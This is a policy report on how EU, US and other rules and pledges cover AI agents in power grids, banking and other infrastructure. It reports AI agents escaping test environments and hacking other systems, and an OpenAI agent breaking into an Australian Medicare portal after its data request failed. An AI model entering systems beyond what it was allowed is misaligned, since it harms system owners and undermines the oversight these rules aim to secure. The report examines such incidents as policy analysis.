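Makers of high-risk systems must assess the risks, build in automatic logging and make sure people can stop the system safely. They must also help the people who oversee it stay alert to automation bias. A utility that uses such a system must assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it.

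Many grid agents probably fall outside this definition. An agent that disconnects an overloaded line is protecting equipment, so it should count. An agent that charges 20,000 home batteries when electricity is cheap serves a commercial purpose, so it may not count, even though a mistake could leave the grid short of power. No court has tested this reading, because the duties don't apply yet.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A utility could therefore buy an agent in mid-2027 and stay outside the rules, at least until a major update.

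Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

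The Commission may soon use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

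The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they ran closed tests and never meant the agents to reach real systems. The Commission could reply that the agents did reach them, and that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest for the unreleased models that worry many of the companies' own employees.

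### Suppliers that many banks share

In finance, the EU also supervises technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must consider whether it depends too much on one supplier, and must have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. EU supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, based partly on how many financial firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. They can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes.

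If a supplier refuses to give the supervisors information, they can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover until it complies, for at most six months. They can't fine it for rejecting a recommendation. National regulators can instead order banks to stop using the supplier, but this threat is hard to carry out when a bank can't manage without the supplier.

The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA is still the existing law that comes closest to addressing a model monoculture, because supervisors look at all of a supplier's financial customers together, though not at its other customers. If the same supplier's agents also ran power grids and phone networks, DORA wouldn't require anyone to assess the effects of all of them failing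 on the same day.

### Older laws in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but some older laws apply whatever software an operator uses. The Federal Power Act makes reliability standards mandatory for companies that own or run large power plants and long-distance lines, and the federal energy regulator can fine companies that break them. A company would still be in violation if an AI agent's mistake caused the breach.

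However, the Act excludes local distribution networks, which mostly fall under state regulation. Home agents operate on these networks, and a million of them could disturb the long-distance grid that the federal standards are meant to protect. New York's audit of AI at its utilities is an attempt to find out what is already in use.

The federal government can also intervene case by case, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Such an order works quickly, but it gives utilities no rule to plan around.

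### Advice and promises

The main official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, limit what each agent can access and plan for unexpected behaviour. They also warn that failures can spread among connected agents. A utility that follows this advice may still not know how its agent will behave alongside a competitor's agent.

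AI companies' most recent joint promise is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signers and describes the text as still open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

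The signers promise three things that bear on agents in infrastructure:

- Developers will have ways to shut down their models' operations, including during training and internal use.
- Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, including early signs of serious harm.

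The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it wouldn't apply to an open-weight model on a utility's own computers. The text sets no deadlines. It mentions "cascading systemic risks", but its evaluation promises cover models, not groups of agents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, that there are no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak to be effective.

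Different countries are also signing different texts. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than 20 countries appealed for stronger human supervision of advanced AI. France, which hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later, did not join them.

### Would a reporting duty have helped Australia?

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records.

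Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and messages tabled in parliament. Suppose Australia had required companies to report such a breach to the responsible officials within 72 hours of discovering it:

| Stage | Actual delay | With a 72-hour duty |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (12 August) | 54 days | 54 days |
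| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency (10 September) | 29 days | 3 days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Little or none |
| Total | 92 days | About 57 days |

The agency would have heard about the hole in its portal almost four weeks earlier. Its own procedures added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later, and they then needed several days to confirm the problem. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks rather than incidents like this one.

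The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found while looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. A company can't report a breach it hasn't found, and a deadline that starts at discovery could even give it a reason not to look. A law that requires reporting therefore needs to require monitoring too.

The EU and California both set a high bar for what counts as an incident. Under the EU's definition, a "serious incident" must have serious consequences, such as a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Under California's law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it points to a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have met either definition, although it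 was the kind of warning that regulators would want.

The Australian review goes further, recommending that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reports that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reports as settled, although the review recommends only considering them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one on options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government plans legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties.

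The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that a regulator could miss important deviations if companies had to report every small one. A sensible compromise might be to require a quick report whenever an agent enters somebody else's system without permission, even if it does no damage, and a monthly summary of other deviations. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and offers to help develop practical rules for disclosure. The offer is useful, but a company shouldn't decide the scope of a rule it has to obey.

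### What falls between the rules

A faster report would help with an incident that one company can recognise. The failures in the grid examples are harder for the law to reach, because each agent may comply with every rule that applies to it:

| Failure | Closest existing rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Home agents cause growing swings in demand | US reliability standards; the EU's high-risk rules | Local networks in the US; agents with a purely commercial job in the EU |
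| A bank, a grid company and a phone network lose the same model | DORA | Every customer outside finance |
| Bidding agents keep prices high without an agreement | Competition law | Usually, any case without some agreement or contact between the firms |
| Two operators' agents follow clashing conventions | The EU's high-risk rules | A test of both agents together |

The AI Act comes close to addressing the problem in the last row by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. But each maker has to meet this requirement separately. In the 600-megawatt example, both makers could show that their agents handle missing or faulty messages, and the two conventions would still clash.

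In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no framework that required or even enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact. Nothing in the AI Act or the Paris Call has closed this gap since.

### Proposals for resilience and shared tests

Pendleton and colleagues propose that the United States apply to AI the practices that already make other technology in essential services resilient. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments and businesses, so existing regulators would presumably enforce the rules in their own sectors. That would avoid a long argument about creating a new agency, but it would also keep the divisions between sectors shown in the table.

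They want the work to start now, because operators will find it harder and more expensive to change course once AI is built into their systems. The obvious objection is cost. They acknowledge that Americans are strongly inclined to resist regulation, but argue that the AI investment boom is strong enough to cover the extra expense. That argument is convincing for companies building data centres, but less so for a small water company that would have to pay for its own backup equipment and drills.

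Others want to change who is in charge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure meets the US criteria for its own critical infrastructure sector, and that existing arrangements don't manage risks to the sector as a whole. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that the designation would unlock federal resources, with the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead, but that the large roles the Commerce and Treasury departments already play in AI policy are an obstacle. The designation would help protect the data centres that agents run on, but wouldn't by itself limit what an agent may do at a power company. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (OT Cyber Coalition, November 2026) focuses on utilities and makes 18 recommendations for protecting operational technology.

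Of the proposals, public research into multi-agent failure addresses the gaps most directly. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, which draws on the work of Hammond and colleagues, argues that companies pay to protect themselves, but that preventing failures of the whole system is a job for governments. It proposes that governments fund the research and that developers publish the results of tests in which different models interact. SIPRI also proposes neutral environments for testing models from competing suppliers, coordinated by bodies such as the UN's telecommunications agency or the network of national AI safety institutes.

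None of these bodies can force a company to take part, and companies may not want to share data with rivals. The essay therefore suggests that governments could require the tests. Even then, nobody could test every combination, because thirty models can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and an update to one model makes many of the results out of date. A grid regulator could make the task manageable by testing only the combinations connected to its grid, and it could make participation a condition of connection.

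### Proposals to limit suppliers and governments

A government would not need a new law to follow Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's advice to buy from several independent suppliers, because it can enforce this through its own contracts. A regulator could borrow DORA's requirement for an exit plan and apply it to private utilities, asking each one to prove that its plan works, for example by moving one district to the replacement agent within five days.

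The EU's Data Act already makes it easier to leave a cloud supplier by requiring providers to help customers move to a rival and banning switching fees from January 2027. But fees are only a small part of a utility's cost of switching agents. Opponents of a second-supplier rule can point out that it costs money every year and may bring little variety, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

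It is harder to limit the people who command agents in government. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules for legitimate use, so that official AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. On a grid, such a rule might require both the grid operator and an independent official to approve an order to cut off power to a whole city, and require the software to send a record of the order to a court.

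Legislators, courts and independent auditors would have to enforce these rules, and a leader who wanted to abuse the agents might first weaken all three. Existing law offers little help. The AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, including some of the uses that matter most here. A supplier can write limits into its contracts, but when Anthropic did, the Pentagon ended the relationship. Requiring a second approval could also delay a legitimate order in an emergency.

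### Pauses and bans

Barnett and Scher's international "off switch" is the most far-reaching of these proposals. It would require governments to track the advanced chips that developers need to train AI, and to enforce a halt on their own companies and on one another. Each government would have a reason to cheat if it expected a rival to do so.

A pause in training new models would leave infrastructure exposed to clashing conventions, growing swings in demand and shared faults, which can all occur with models already on sale. The agents now in use would keep running under the same incomplete rules. But a pause would slow the growth of attackers' abilities and give regulators more time to arrange joint tests.

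Extending a pause from training to use would also make it harder to enforce. Large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, so inspectors can look for them in data centres. They would have much more trouble finding an agent that runs on a household computer and manages a battery.
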